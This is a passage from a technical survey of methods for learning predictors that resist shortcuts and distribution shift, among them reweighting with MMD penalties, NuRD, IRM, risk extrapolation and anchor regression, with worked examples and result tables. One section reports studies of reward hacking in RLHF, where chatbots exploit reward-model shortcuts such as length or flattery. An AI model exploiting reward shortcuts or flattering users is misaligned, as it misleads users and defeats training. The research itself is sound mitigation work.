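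Removing parts of the method one at a time showed that weighting the penalty brought the largest gain. With an unweighted penalty, the predictor was fairly robust but performed poorly, as the theory predicts.

They also trained on birds whose backgrounds were independent of the label. Every method was then robust, but the penalized models still had the highest AUROC, which supports the claim that the penalty makes better use of limited data. That result came from the main experiments' 500 backgrounds, which were hand-picked because many of the originals were hard to tell apart (a water scene might show mostly trees). With the original backgrounds, again independent of the label, no method was clearly best.

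The second task was to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. Makar and colleagues removed most healthy women from the training data, so that 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. Since 30% of all patients had pneumonia, the formula gives a healthy woman a weight of 7 and a woman with pneumonia a weight of 0.33. In the shifted test data, pneumonia was equally common in both sexes. The table gives average AUROC over five simulations.

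| Method | With shift | Without shift |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting and weighted penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Weighting alone | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Penalty within each label | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Unweighted penalty | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Standard training | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Risk extrapolation, a method built for data from several environments, scored 0.57 and 0.60.

The most informative comparison is with weighting alone. Adding the penalty raised the score by 0.06 under the shift and lowered it by 0.01 without the shift, and all four scores had standard errors below 0.02. The low scores for standard training are harder to interpret. A model that exploits the shortcut should do well when the shortcut still works, yet standard training scored 0.15 below weighting alone in that setting. Its standard errors were above 0.06, so some of its runs probably went badly for reasons unrelated to the shift. The test also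 reduced the association only to zero and didn't reverse it.

### Penalizing within each label

A developer can avoid the weights by using a penalty that compares representations only among cases with the same label. Veitch and colleagues use this penalty when the label affects the features, because the independence they derived for that case holds without weighting. In fairness research, independence given the label is called equalized odds, and independence without regard to the label is called demographic parity.

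Both penalties were also tested on MultiNLI, where the shortcut is negation words. The penalty applied within each label substantially raised worst-group accuracy and lowered overall accuracy only slightly. The unconditional penalty, applied without weights, did not improve on ordinary training.

On the X-rays, however, the penalty within each label scored 0.04 lower than the weighted one under the shift and 0.12 lower without it. Makar and colleagues suspect that the cause is the small batches used to train neural networks. The penalty within each label needs cases from all four combinations of label and shortcut. In the two-feature example, a batch of 16 contains on average 0.8 cases from each rare combination, and a given rare combination is missing from 44% of batches. In their bird experiments, the penalty within each label had much lower accuracy than the weighted one at a batch size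 of 16, and its AUROC varied more at every batch size.

The weighted penalty only requires dividing a batch by shortcut value, but it also relies on the rare cases because they have large weights. A developer who can use large batches has less reason to prefer it.

### Nuisance-randomized distillation

Makar and colleagues assume one shortcut with two values. Real backgrounds vary in many ways, and a hospital's scanner can leave traces across a whole image that nobody has described. Puli and colleagues developed nuisance-randomized distillation (NuRD) for such shortcuts. The developer marks a part of the image that carries the shortcut but no direct information about the label, such as the border of a chest X-ray outside the lungs, and uses it as V.

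NuRD's first step produces data that approximate samples from P°. One version weights each case by u(y, v) = P(y)/P(y | v). It estimates P(y | v) with a network that predicts the label from the border alone. This network might memorize its training cases and produce useless weights, so NuRD trains it on one part of the data and uses it to compute weights for another. A second version trains an image generator and uses it to draw new images, with label and border chosen independently.

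The second step, distillation, finds a representation r(X) that predicts the label well while keeping the pair (Y, r(X)) independent of the border. This requirement is stricter than Makar and colleagues' penalty, which concerns the representation alone. In the fog example, the predictor that follows the reliable feature satisfies that penalty but not this requirement, because the feature's link to the label is weaker in fog. Puli and colleagues' theory would allow a representation that also includes the fog, but they rule such representations out in training because the search could otherwise get stuck on ones that describe only the background.

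NuRD was tested on targets where the shortcut agrees with the label 10% of the time, compared with 90% in the training data. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over ten runs for ERM and for NuRD with weighting.

| Task | ERM, source | ERM, target | NuRD, source | NuRD, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 90 | 10 | 75 | 75 |
| Birds, image border as shortcut | 91 | 66 | 85 | 83 |
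| Pneumonia, X-ray border as shortcut | 89 | 37 | 75 | 61 |

On the digits, 75% is the best possible accuracy without color. On the birds, a network trained on data without the association reached 90%, so using a crude record of the background recovered most of the lost accuracy. The X-rays came from two hospital datasets, one supplying most of the pneumonia cases and the other most of the healthy ones. On them, NuRD's accuracy still fell by 14 points from source to target, which suggests that the border doesn't capture every difference between the two datasets.

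The version with generated images did worse, scoring 68% on the digits and 41% on the X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. Bird classifiers trained on generated images did no better than chance on real ones. Puli and colleagues suggest that the small training set of 3,510 images may be the cause.

### Several shortcuts

Medical records often contain dozens of auxiliary labels, and a developer may not know which of them mark shortcuts. Weighting on all of them is wasteful. With 12 binary auxiliary labels and a binary main label there are 8,192 combinations, most of them rare or absent, whereas two relevant auxiliary labels give only eight. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, prove that it is enough to handle the auxiliary labels that directly affect the image and are associated with the main label without causing it or being caused by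 it. They find these with two tests:

1. Drop an auxiliary label if it is independent of the main label given the other auxiliary labels.
2. Train a network on half of the data to predict all remaining auxiliary labels from the image. On the other half, drop an auxiliary label if the network's output is independent of it given the main label and the other auxiliary labels.

The network is needed because independence tests work badly on raw images, which have too many dimensions. Ten simulations with bird images included two real shortcuts (the background and black patches that imitate camera faults) and ten auxiliary labels that left no trace in the image. Tests on the network's output found exactly the two shortcuts in all ten simulations, while tests on the raw images found both in only one.

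Zheng and Makar compute weights for shortcuts of any type by shuffling the main labels in a copy of the data, which breaks the labels' link to the shortcuts. They then train a classifier to tell shuffled cases from original ones and use its odds as the weights. They also replace the MMD with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a related dependence measure that can handle variables with many values. For model selection, they compare the measured dependence with its value in 100 shuffled copies of the validation data, which avoids the t-test's problem with estimates that can't be negative.

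In the bird experiment, this method had the highest AUROC when both shortcuts were reversed, ahead of the versions that used all 12 auxiliary labels. The second experiment is weaker evidence. Its task was to grade diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale, with an artificial patch as the only shortcut. When the shortcut was reversed, the method reached an AUROC of 0.72, against 0.69 for standard training and 0.68 for weighting alone. Zheng and Makar say it "vastly outperforms" the others, but its standard error was 0.026, almost as large as its lead over standard training.

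### Reward models for language models

Researchers have recently used the same penalties in training chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to score the preferred response higher, and the chatbot is then trained to get high scores. If people tend to prefer longer or more flattering responses, the reward model can learn length or flattery as a shortcut, and the chatbot will exploit it.

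*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds an MMD penalty to the reward model's loss. The method sorts responses into bins by the shortcut, such as length, and penalizes differences between the bins. An unconditional version compares the bins across all responses, a conditional version compares them separately for preferred and rejected responses, and neither uses weights.

Wang and colleagues tested for flattery using questions in which the user suggests the correct answer but expresses doubt. The phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred response in 80% of pairs and the rejected one in the other 20%. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against each reward model, then sampled 50 responses to each test question. All 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of questions with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8%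 with the conditional one.

The conditional penalty did better, which is consistent with Makar and colleagues' argument about unweighted penalties. Most responses with the phrase were the preferred ones, so a reward model that ranks responses correctly must score them higher on average, and the unconditional penalty discourages this. Weights of 0.625 and 2.5 would have removed the conflict. The experiment also provides little evidence about harmful flattery, because the user's suggestion was always correct.

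In another test, the models classified reviews as positive or negative after training on data in which every positive review mentioned one concept, such as food. Bias is how far mentioning a concept pushes the model toward one answer. The table shows accuracy (in percent, on reviews that mention the concept) and the size of the bias, both averaged over three concepts per dataset.

| Reward model | Yelp: accuracy, bias | IMDB: accuracy, bias | Amazon: accuracy, bias |
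|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1, 13.9 | 73.9, 18.2 | 67.0, 9.9 |
| Unconditional penalty | 97.7, 3.8 | 88.0, 11.7 | 65.3, 2.3 |
| Conditional penalty | 98.6, 0.6 | 57.6, 6.2 | 82.4, 1.8 |

Both penalties reduced the bias on all three datasets, but the conditional one lowered accuracy on IMDB by 16 points, and the unconditional one lowered it slightly on Amazon. Wang and colleagues leave the reasons to future work. On a measure of demographic discrimination where lower is better, the unconditional penalty scored 0.058, compared with 0.084 for the conditional one and 0.121 for the ordinary reward model. A developer can't assume that the penalty that worked for one shortcut will work for another.

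*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead splits the representation into a causal part, which predicts preferences, and a non-causal part, from which adversarial training removes any information about the reward. It, too, tests invariance to length and flattery.

### Unlabeled shortcuts and missing combinations

All methods that use auxiliary labels require someone to have recorded the shortcut. Zheng and Makar's tests can pick shortcuts out of a long list but can't find one that is missing from it. Makar and colleagues suggest looking for unknown shortcuts with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. Zheng and Makar are more skeptical, citing user studies in which such maps often did little to explain what a model relies on. *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that the need for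 extra labels also limits the use of invariance penalties and related remedies in language models.

The source data must also contain every combination of label and shortcut that can occur in the target, since reweighting can't make up for a missing combination. Penalizing within each label doesn't help, because the penalty compares cases from both shortcut values. A more detailed record of the shortcut makes this problem worse. For example, an image border may predict the label almost perfectly, leaving very few cases in which the two disagree.

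Zheng and Makar advise checking for missing combinations before training. They say no learning method can be expected to generalize to a missing combination without strong assumptions or additional data.

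## Learning what is invariant from several training environments

A developer without a causal graph or labels for the shortcut may still have data from several environments, such as hospitals or years. If a feature predicts the label well in one hospital and poorly in another, the developer can see that its link to the label is unstable, even without knowing the cause. Suppose one environment in the two-feature example has p = 0.9 and another has p = 0.7.

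| Rule | Risk at p = 0.9 | Risk at p = 0.7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the reliable feature | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Follow the shortcut | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

If the developer pools equal amounts of data from both environments, the two rules have the same average risk, so ERM does not favor the reliable one. The developer can see the difference only by keeping the environments separate.

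Group DRO, with the environments as its groups, would pick the reliable rule here because its worst-case risk is 0.20, compared with 0.30 for the shortcut rule. But the shortcut rule has the smaller worst-case risk whenever every p is above 0.8, so group DRO would pick it if the environments had p = 0.95 and p = 0.85. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that minimizing the largest training risk protects only against distributions between the training environments. They want to extrapolate by treating the change from 0.95 to 0.85 as a sign that p could fall much further.

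### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a property of causal parents. If the environments differ only in ways that leave the label's own mechanism alone, then the label has the same distribution given its causal parents in every environment. Bühlmann credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with this observation in 1943, and says that researchers only recently began to reason in the other direction, from invariance to causes. The method has three steps:

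1. For every set of features, test whether the label has the same distribution given those features in all environments.
2. Keep the sets that the test does not reject at significance level α.
3. Return the features that belong to every set kept.

Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied more when researchers had knocked out other genes than when they had not, so the empty set of features fails the test. Given the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, so the set containing that gene passes.

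The coverage guarantee is

P(the returned features are all causal parents of the label) ≥ 1 − α.

The true set of the label's parents is invariant, so a valid test accepts it with probability at least 1 − α. When the test accepts it, the intersection of all accepted sets contains only parents. This guarantee requires that no environment intervenes on the label and that no hidden confounder links the label to its parents. It holds even if the developer doesn't know which features the environments changed, or if the environments don't differ at all. If they don't differ, the method will usually return the empty set, which is correct because it includes no feature that isn't a parent.

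The guarantee covers features that are wrongly included, but not features that are wrongly left out. In the two-feature example, the label is balanced in both environments, so the empty set passes the invariance test and the intersection is empty. The empty result is correct because both features are effects of the label, but it gives the developer no predictor.

Even a nonempty answer may not be usable for prediction. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) describes a label with two parents, X₁ and X₃, where X₃ depends on another feature, X₂. If the environments change only X₁ and X₂, the sets {X₁, X₃} and {X₁, X₂} are both invariant. The method returns only X₁, which is a parent of the label but is not an invariant set by itself.

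Weak tests make omissions more common. For linear models, the standard test fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether its residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment. Zhang and colleagues give an example where a feature's regression coefficient is 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, yet the pooled residuals have identical distributions. The test therefore accepts the wrong feature and the true parent as separate sets, so the intersection of the accepted sets is empty.

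The method can also be slow because it tests subsets of features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. Testing subsets of pixels wouldn't help with images even if it were fast, because no single pixel causes the label.

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) for such inputs. Instead of choosing among given features, IRM learns a representation Φ of the input, along with a predictor w that takes the representation and returns a guess. The same w must be the best choice in every environment:

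minimize over Φ and w: Σ R_e(w∘Φ), summed over the training environments e,

subject to: for each e, no other predictor w′ has a lower risk R_e(w′∘Φ).

Under squared loss, this means that the average label given the representation is the same in every environment. A representation that keeps only the reliable feature satisfies this constraint, because the best prediction is 0.6 times that feature at both values of p. The constraint rules out keeping only the shortcut, because the best prediction then changes from 0.8 times the shortcut at p = 0.9 to 0.4 times the shortcut at p = 0.7.

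The constraint contains a separate optimization problem for each environment, which makes it hard to use with neural networks. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w as multiplication by 1 and checks whether rescaling the prediction would lower the risk anywhere:

minimize over Φ: Σ { R_e(Φ) + λ · [derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1]² }.

Here Φ is the whole predictor and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Under squared loss, the derivative is 2(E[Φ²] − E[ΦY]). For 0.6 times the reliable feature, both averages are 0.36, so the penalty is zero. For 0.6 times the shortcut, the derivative is −0.24 at p = 0.9 and +0.24 at p = 0.7, because a larger multiple would lower the loss in the first environment and a smaller one would lower it in the second.

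Arjovsky and colleagues prove that in linear models, a representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments, if there are enough training environments and they are sufficiently varied. With d input features and a representation that keeps r independent combinations of them, the proof requires more than d − r + d/r environments. For ten features, that is more than 7 if r = 5 and more than 19 if r = 1. They consider this requirement pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments. They tried but failed to prove a similar result for nonlinear models.

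### Penalizing differences in risk

Risk extrapolation, proposed by Krueger and co-authors, compares the risks directly:

minimize over f: mean of the R_e(f) + β × variance of the R_e(f).

In the example with p = 0.9 and p = 0.7, the variance of the risk is 0.01 for the shortcut rule and zero for the reliable rule. The two rules have the same mean risk, so any positive β selects the reliable rule. The choice of β matters more when the environments are similar. With p = 0.9 and p = 0.8, the shortcut rule has a mean risk of 0.15 and a variance of 0.0025, so the reliable rule is selected only if β exceeds 20.

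Risk extrapolation looks for a risk-invariant predictor, while IRM looks for an invariant function, meaning a relation between representation and label that stays the same. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, show how the two can differ in the first section's linear model, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Let the noise in X₁, Y and X₂ have variances σ₁², σ_Y² and σ₂². The predictor b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ has the squared error

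(b₁ + b₂ − 1)² σ₁² + (b₂ − 1)² σ_Y² + b₂² σ₂².

For the risk to stay the same whatever values a variance takes, the coefficient in front of that variance must be zero.

| Variances that differ between environments | Best predictor with equal risks | Its risk |
|---|---|---|
| σ₂² | X₁ | σ_Y² |
| σ₁² and σ₂² | X₁ | σ_Y² |
| σ_Y² | X₂ | σ₂² |
| σ₁² and σ_Y² | X₂ | σ₂² |
| σ_Y² and σ₂² | None | – |

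The third and fourth rows are the problem cases. If the label is noisier in some environments than in others, the causal predictor X₁ has unequal risks, and equalizing the risks selects X₂, an effect of the label. For example, suppose σ₁² = σ₂² = 1, and σ_Y² is 1 in one environment and 4 in another. Predicting with X₁ gives risks of 1 and 4, while predicting with X₂ gives a risk of 1 in both. IRM can still recover the causal predictor, because regression on X₁ has a coefficient of 1 in both environments.

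X₂ is the wrong choice if its mechanism can change later, for example if someone sets it to a million. But if only the label noise can change, X₂ has the smaller worst-case risk, because the causal predictor's error grows with the noise. Eastwood and colleagues conclude that invariant functions are suited to finding causes and invariant risks to achieving stable performance.

Their analysis needs a correction when only σ₁² differs. They say the best predictor with equal risks is then X₁ or X₂, depending on which of the other two noise variances is smaller. But a mixture of both features minimizes the risk. With σ_Y² = σ₂² = 1, a weight of ½ on each gives a risk of 0.5, half the risk of either feature alone. This mixture is the ordinary regression on both features, so it is also an invariant function. If the mechanism of X₂ never changes in training, neither kind of invariance will show that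 X₂ is fragile.

IRM's advantage with noisy labels also depends on the type of label. Noise in a numerical label averages out and leaves the mean of Y given X₁ unchanged, but noise in a ±1 label changes that mean. For example, if the reliable feature's accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the average label given a positive feature falls from 0.6 to 0.4, so the mean as a function of X₁ is no longer invariant either.

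### Quantile risk minimization

Eastwood and colleagues assume that training and target environments are random draws from the same distribution over environments. They then minimize the risk that a predictor stays below with a chosen probability α:

minimize over f and t: t, subject to P(R_e(f) ≤ t) ≥ α.

The objective is the median risk across environments when α = 0.5 and the worst-case risk, ignoring environments with probability zero, when α = 1. An intermediate value such as α = 0.9 lets a developer aim for low risk in 90% of hospitals.

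A few training environments give little information about the upper tail of the risks, so the method fits a smooth curve to the observed risks and minimizes the curve's α-quantile. The curve's tail extends beyond the largest training risk, and further when the risks are more spread out. As α approaches 1, the spread dominates the quantile and the method approaches a predictor with equal risks across environments. With a normal curve and environments at p = 0.9 and p = 0.8, the shortcut rule's risks have a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Its quantile exceeds the reliable rule's risk of 0.20 when α is above about 0.84.

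This α is easier to interpret than a penalty weight, but it is accurate as a probability only when there are many environments. Eastwood and colleagues trained the method on animal photographs from 243 cameras and tested it on photographs from 48 others. Training with α = 0.9 kept the risk below 1.81 on 90% of the test cameras, compared with 2.73 for ERM.

The method also has the same difficulty with label noise. The proof that it recovers the causal predictor in a linear model as α approaches 1 requires the causal predictor's risk to be the same in every environment.

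### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) in 2019 on Colored MNIST, a set of artificially colored handwritten digits. The label indicates whether the digit is below 5, but the label was flipped in 25% of cases, so a predictor based on shape can be at most 75% accurate. Color agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test cases. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, close to the 73.0% test accuracy of a network trained on uncolored digits.

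Eastwood and colleagues later repeated the test from two starting points. The table gives percentage accuracy in the test environment.

| Method | Random start | Start from a network trained briefly with ERM |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Group DRO | 27.3 | 29.0 |
| IRM | 52.5 | 69.7 |
| Risk extrapolation | 55.2 | 71.6 |
| Quantile risk minimization | 53.4 | 71.4 |

The network trained on uncolored digits reached 72.1%. Group DRO fails because color is at least 80% accurate in both training environments, while shape is only 75% accurate. Following color therefore gives a lower worst-case training risk than following shape.

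The invariance methods did much better, but only from the second starting point. Without it, all three were within about 5 points of random guessing. The test is also unusually favorable to them because it has one shortcut with two values, the shape's link to the label is exactly the same in every environment, and the amount of label noise doesn't change.

### How IRM can miss the invariant predictor

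*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) analyzes IRM in a classification model where some features keep the same relationship to the label across environments and others, the unstable features, don't. If the training environments don't outnumber the unstable features, IRM can rely on those features even with unlimited data.

An example with two shortcuts and two environments shows why. Suppose each shortcut equals some multiple of the label plus noise of fixed size. The multiples are 2 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 2 in the second. Each shortcut's relationship to the label changes between environments, but their sum equals 3 times the label plus noise in both. IRM will use the sum alongside the reliable feature, because the sum passes the invariance check and lowers the training risk. In a target where both multiples are −1, the sum is negatively related to the label.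 If a third training environment had both multiples equal to 1, the sum would fail the invariance check, and no other weighted sum of the two shortcuts would pass in all three environments.

The result for nonlinear models is worse, because a flexible predictor can behave like the invariant one in the region where the training data lie and use the shortcuts everywhere else. Such a predictor has almost no penalty in training but fails like ERM on a target whose cases mostly lie outside that region. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* concludes that, in this setting, IRM can fail badly unless the target is sufficiently similar to the training environments. This is a serious objection because IRM is meant to extrapolate.

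Arjovsky and colleagues had left open whether some predictors that aren't invariant could have both low risk and a low penalty under IRMv1. Kamath and colleagues show that they can, even in problems with two binary features. A variation on the running example demonstrates this, with a reliable feature that is right in 90% of cases, squared loss, and the same environments, p = 0.9 and p = 0.7. The invariant predictor is 0.8 times the reliable feature. A second predictor also takes its sign from the reliable feature, but has size 0.96 when the shortcut agrees with that feature and 0.29 when it doesn't.

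| Predictor | Loss at p = 0.9 | Loss at p = 0.7 | Loss at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant predictor | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Second predictor | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| ERM on the pooled data | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

The second predictor depends on the shortcut, yet its IRMv1 penalty is zero in both environments, because no rescaling of the whole predictor would lower the loss in either. Its average training loss is 0.30, below the invariant predictor's 0.36, so IRMv1 selects it for any λ. At p = 0.1, this predictor does worse than ERM. More environments of the same kind wouldn't help, because for a fixed predictor the derivative in the penalty is linear in p, so if it is zero at two values of p, it is zero at every p.

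The original IRM constraint would reject this predictor, because the average label given its output differs between environments. The failure occurs because the practical version of the constraint checks only one number per environment. The failure with too few environments also affects the original constraint, since the sum of the two shortcuts satisfies it.

### Checking every selected feature

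Several later methods for linear models return to choosing among given features, where a stricter check is possible. Environment-invariant least squares, by Fan and co-authors (2024), adds a penalty to the pooled squared error. For a set S of selected features and coefficients b, the penalty is zero only if

E[(Y − bᵀX) X_j] = 0 for every feature j in S and every environment.

If an equation holds, changing the coefficient of that one selected feature would not lower the error in that environment. The second predictor in the last table fails this check. For the reliable feature, the left side is −0.04 at p = 0.9 and +0.07 at p = 0.7, so the error would fall with less weight on that feature in the first environment and with more weight in the second.

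Because the method also minimizes prediction error, it can choose among several invariant sets. In the two-feature example it selects the reliable feature, where invariant causal prediction returned nothing. To recover the causal coefficients, it needs environments that differ enough that any set including a feature correlated with the noise in the label has different regression coefficients in at least two of them. The method makes no assumption about how the environments changed the features, but its exact version has to search all subsets of the features.

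Gu et al. (2025) extended the approach to nonlinear relationships with adversarial invariance learning, which trains neural networks against an adversary to find invariant predictors. This removes the linearity assumption but makes the optimization much harder.

Henzi and co-authors (2025) consider predictions that are whole probability distributions. Their method, invariant probabilistic prediction, equalizes risks across environments as risk extrapolation does, but measures them with a proper scoring rule, a loss that is lowest on average when the forecast is the true distribution. They show that an invariant prediction of this kind generally doesn't exist under arbitrary shifts, so the developer has to restrict the shifts and choose a suitable score. For example, if the label is noisier for older patients, even the true distribution will usually score worse in a hospital with more older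 patients.

### The mixed-integer method

Zhang and colleagues require both the regression coefficients and the risks to match. For each set S, their invariance score adds up the differences over all pairs of environments e and e′:

I(S) = Σ ω · { ‖b_e − b_e′‖² + ρ (R_e − R_e′)² },

where b_e and R_e are the coefficients and squared error of a regression on S in environment e, ω weights the pair, and ρ sets the importance of the risks. The method minimizes

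pooled squared error + γ · I(S) + λ · (number of features in S).

Comparing risks across environments can reveal a shortcut that comparing coefficients does not. In one of their examples, a variable that is an effect of the label has a regression coefficient of ½ in both environments, but the risk is 1 in one and 1.5 in the other. They also tested slightly altered versions with 500 cases per environment, because the coefficients match only for exact parameter values that a real dataset would never have. Environment-invariant least squares still often selected the shortcut.

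But the second check brings back the problem with label noise, because if the amount of noise differs between environments, the causal parents have unequal risks and the score penalizes the correct set. Zhang and colleagues assume that the label noise has the same distribution in every environment. They also assume a linear relationship, no hidden confounders, and environments varied enough that any set with a spurious feature has coefficients or risk that differ between them.

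The other contribution is computational. The method represents each feature by a variable that is 1 if the set includes it and 0 if not, and formulates the problem so that it becomes convex when these variables can take any value between 0 and 1. A solver can then calculate a lower bound on the objective for whole families of sets and discard families that can't beat the best set found so far. It also reports how far that best set could be from the optimum, which IRM's training procedure can't do. A faster version adds or removes one feature at a time but doesn't bound this gap.

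Zhang and colleagues also use the score to test which features are causal parents. For each feature, they find the most invariant set that leaves it out. If even this set has a high score, every invariant set must contain the feature, so the feature is a causal parent. With enough data, the probability of returning any feature that isn't a parent is at most α, a guarantee similar to that of invariant causal prediction. In simulations with ten features, the test found more true parents than invariant causal prediction and stayed within its error limit.

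Their simulations with more features are less informative about the competing methods. To limit running time, they restricted invariant causal prediction to 10 features and environment-invariant least squares to 15. In the largest problems, the label had more parents than either limit, so neither method could have found them all.

They also used data from a light tunnel, a laboratory device in which the causes of a sensor reading are known. The task was to find the five causes of an infrared measurement among 11 variables, using three to ten environments with 1,000 cases each. With more environments, the faster version of their method had the highest F1 score, which combines the share of true causes found with the share of selections that are correct, even though two of the causes, the angles of the polarizers, have nonlinear effects. Adversarial invariance learning allows for such effects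 but found none of the causes, even after more than 1,000 seconds of training. Zhang and colleagues suspect a problem with its optimization, so the result is little evidence for or against the idea behind it.

These experiments measure how well the methods find causes, not their risk in a new environment. With hidden confounders, the regression coefficients can vary between environments even when the causal effects don't. For that case, Zhang and colleagues propose a different score, under the assumption that the environments change only the amount of noise in the features. Anchor regression also allows hidden confounders.

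## Guarding against shifts of limited size

Rothenhäusler and colleagues designed anchor regression for developers who expect only limited shifts and don't want to sacrifice as much predictive accuracy as full invariance would require. It needs an anchor, a variable that identifies the source of shifts, such as the hospital, the date or the laboratory batch. Only the training data must include the anchor. The developer also chooses a robustness strength γ, which sets how large a shift the predictor should withstand.

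### The objective

Let r = Y − bᵀX be the residual of a linear predictor with coefficients b, with all variables centered at zero. Let P_A r be the part of the residual that a linear regression on the anchor A can explain. If the anchor is a category such as the hospital, P_A r is the mean residual in each hospital. Anchor regression solves

minimize over b: E[r²] + (γ − 1) · E[(P_A r)²].

For γ above 1, the second term penalizes a predictor that guesses systematically too high in one hospital and too low in another.

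At γ = 0, anchor regression removes the anchor's influence from the features and label before fitting. At γ = 1, the penalty vanishes, leaving ordinary least squares. As γ grows, the solution approaches instrumental variables regression, which economists use to estimate causal effects despite hidden confounders. This limit gives the causal coefficients if the anchor affects the label only through the features, is unrelated to the hidden confounders, and shifts the features in enough different ways. Anchor regression requires none of these conditions, so the anchor may also act directly on the label or on hidden variables.

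With hospitals as the anchor, the developer multiplies each hospital mean's distance from the overall mean by √γ, keeps each patient's deviation from the hospital mean unchanged, and runs least squares on the transformed data. At γ = 4, this doubles the differences between hospitals. Standard p-values from that regression are not valid.

### The penalty as a worst-case risk

The main theorem assumes a linear structural causal model in which the anchor adds a shift MA to the equations for the features, the label and the hidden variables. M is a fixed matrix that determines which variables the anchor moves and by how much. In a target distribution, some other shift v replaces MA. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for every b,

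E[r²] + (γ − 1) · E[(P_A r)²] = sup of E_v[r²] over all shifts v with E[vvᵀ] ≼ γ · M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ.

The sign ≼ means that, in every direction, the mean square of v is at most γ times that of the training shifts. Shifts can therefore be up to √γ times their typical size in training, but only in directions in which the anchor moved the data.

This holds because the residual in a linear model is the sum of a noise term and a term proportional to the shift. The two terms are independent, so the risk is the sum of their mean squares. In training, the shift term is P_A r. Multiplying the mean square of the shifts by γ multiplies the shift term's contribution to the risk by γ and leaves the noise term unchanged, which gives the objective.

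Ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, also minimizes a worst-case risk, in this case when each feature may carry extra independent measurement error up to a fixed variance. It guards equally against errors in every feature, while anchor regression uses the training data to determine which shifts to guard against.

With limited data, accuracy depends most on the size of the smallest environment. Rothenhäusler and colleagues analyze a version that weights all m environments equally and adds a lasso penalty, which sets many coefficients to zero. Under normal noise and a condition on how strongly the features are correlated, its worst-case risk exceeds the lowest possible by a term of order k(log d + log m)/n_min, where k is the number of nonzero coefficients in the ideal solution, d is the number of features, and n_min is the number of cases in the smallest environment.

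### A worked example

Let X = A + H and Y = X + H, where A is the anchor and H is a hidden confounder. A and H are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in training. The causal slope is 1, because raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit. Least squares gives 1.5, because a high X is also a sign of a high H, which raises Y further.

A predictor with slope b has the residual (1 − b)A + (2 − b)H. If the mean square of A changes to s, the risk is

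(1 − b)² s + (2 − b)².

In training, s = 1, so the anchor objective is γ(1 − b)² + (2 − b)², which is the risk at s = γ. The slope b = (γ + 2)/(γ + 1) minimizes it.

| Slope | Risk at s = 1 | Risk at s = 4 | Risk at s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (least squares, γ = 1) | 0.50 | 1.25 | 25.25 |
| 1.2 (anchor regression, γ = 4) | 0.68 | 0.80 | 4.64 |
| 1 (causal, γ → ∞) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best slope for each s | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

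The causal slope has twice the risk of least squares on the training distribution, and least squares has the lower risk of the two for any s below 3. The slope of 1.2 has the lowest risk of the three when s is between about 1.9 and 9. A developer who chose γ = 4 and met a shift of s = 8 would still do slightly better than with the causal slope, but at s = 100 the causal slope is far better.

If features, label and anchor are jointly normal, γ can also be interpreted without a causal model. Anchor regression then minimizes a quantile of the risk across anchor values, and γ determines which quantile. In the example, A² is below 4 with probability 0.954, so γ = 4 minimizes the 95.4% quantile. The quantile risk minimization of Eastwood and colleagues has the same aim but doesn't assume that the data are normal.

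Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that if the solutions at γ = 0 and γ → ∞ agree, every γ gives the same coefficients. If some choice of coefficients also makes the residual uncorrelated with the anchor, this common solution has the same risk under shifts of any size in the directions the anchor can move, and no other linear predictor does better under any of them. Developers can check whether the two solutions agree in their data. In the example they don't, since the slope is 2 at γ = 0 and 1 as γ → ∞.

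### When the anchor moves the hidden variable

The causal slope looks safe in the table because the anchor moves only X. Suppose instead that the anchor moves the confounder:

H = A + U, X = H + N, Y = X + H,

where A, U and N are independent with variance 1 in training. The causal slope is still 1, but the risk is now (2 − b)²(s + 1) + (1 − b)².

| Slope | Risk at s = 1 | Risk at s = 4 | Risk at s = 100 |
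|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 (least squares) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 11.67 |
| 1.83 (anchor regression, γ = 4) | 0.75 | 0.83 | 3.50 |
| 2 (anchor regression, γ → ∞) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 (causal) | 2.00 | 5.00 | 101.00 |

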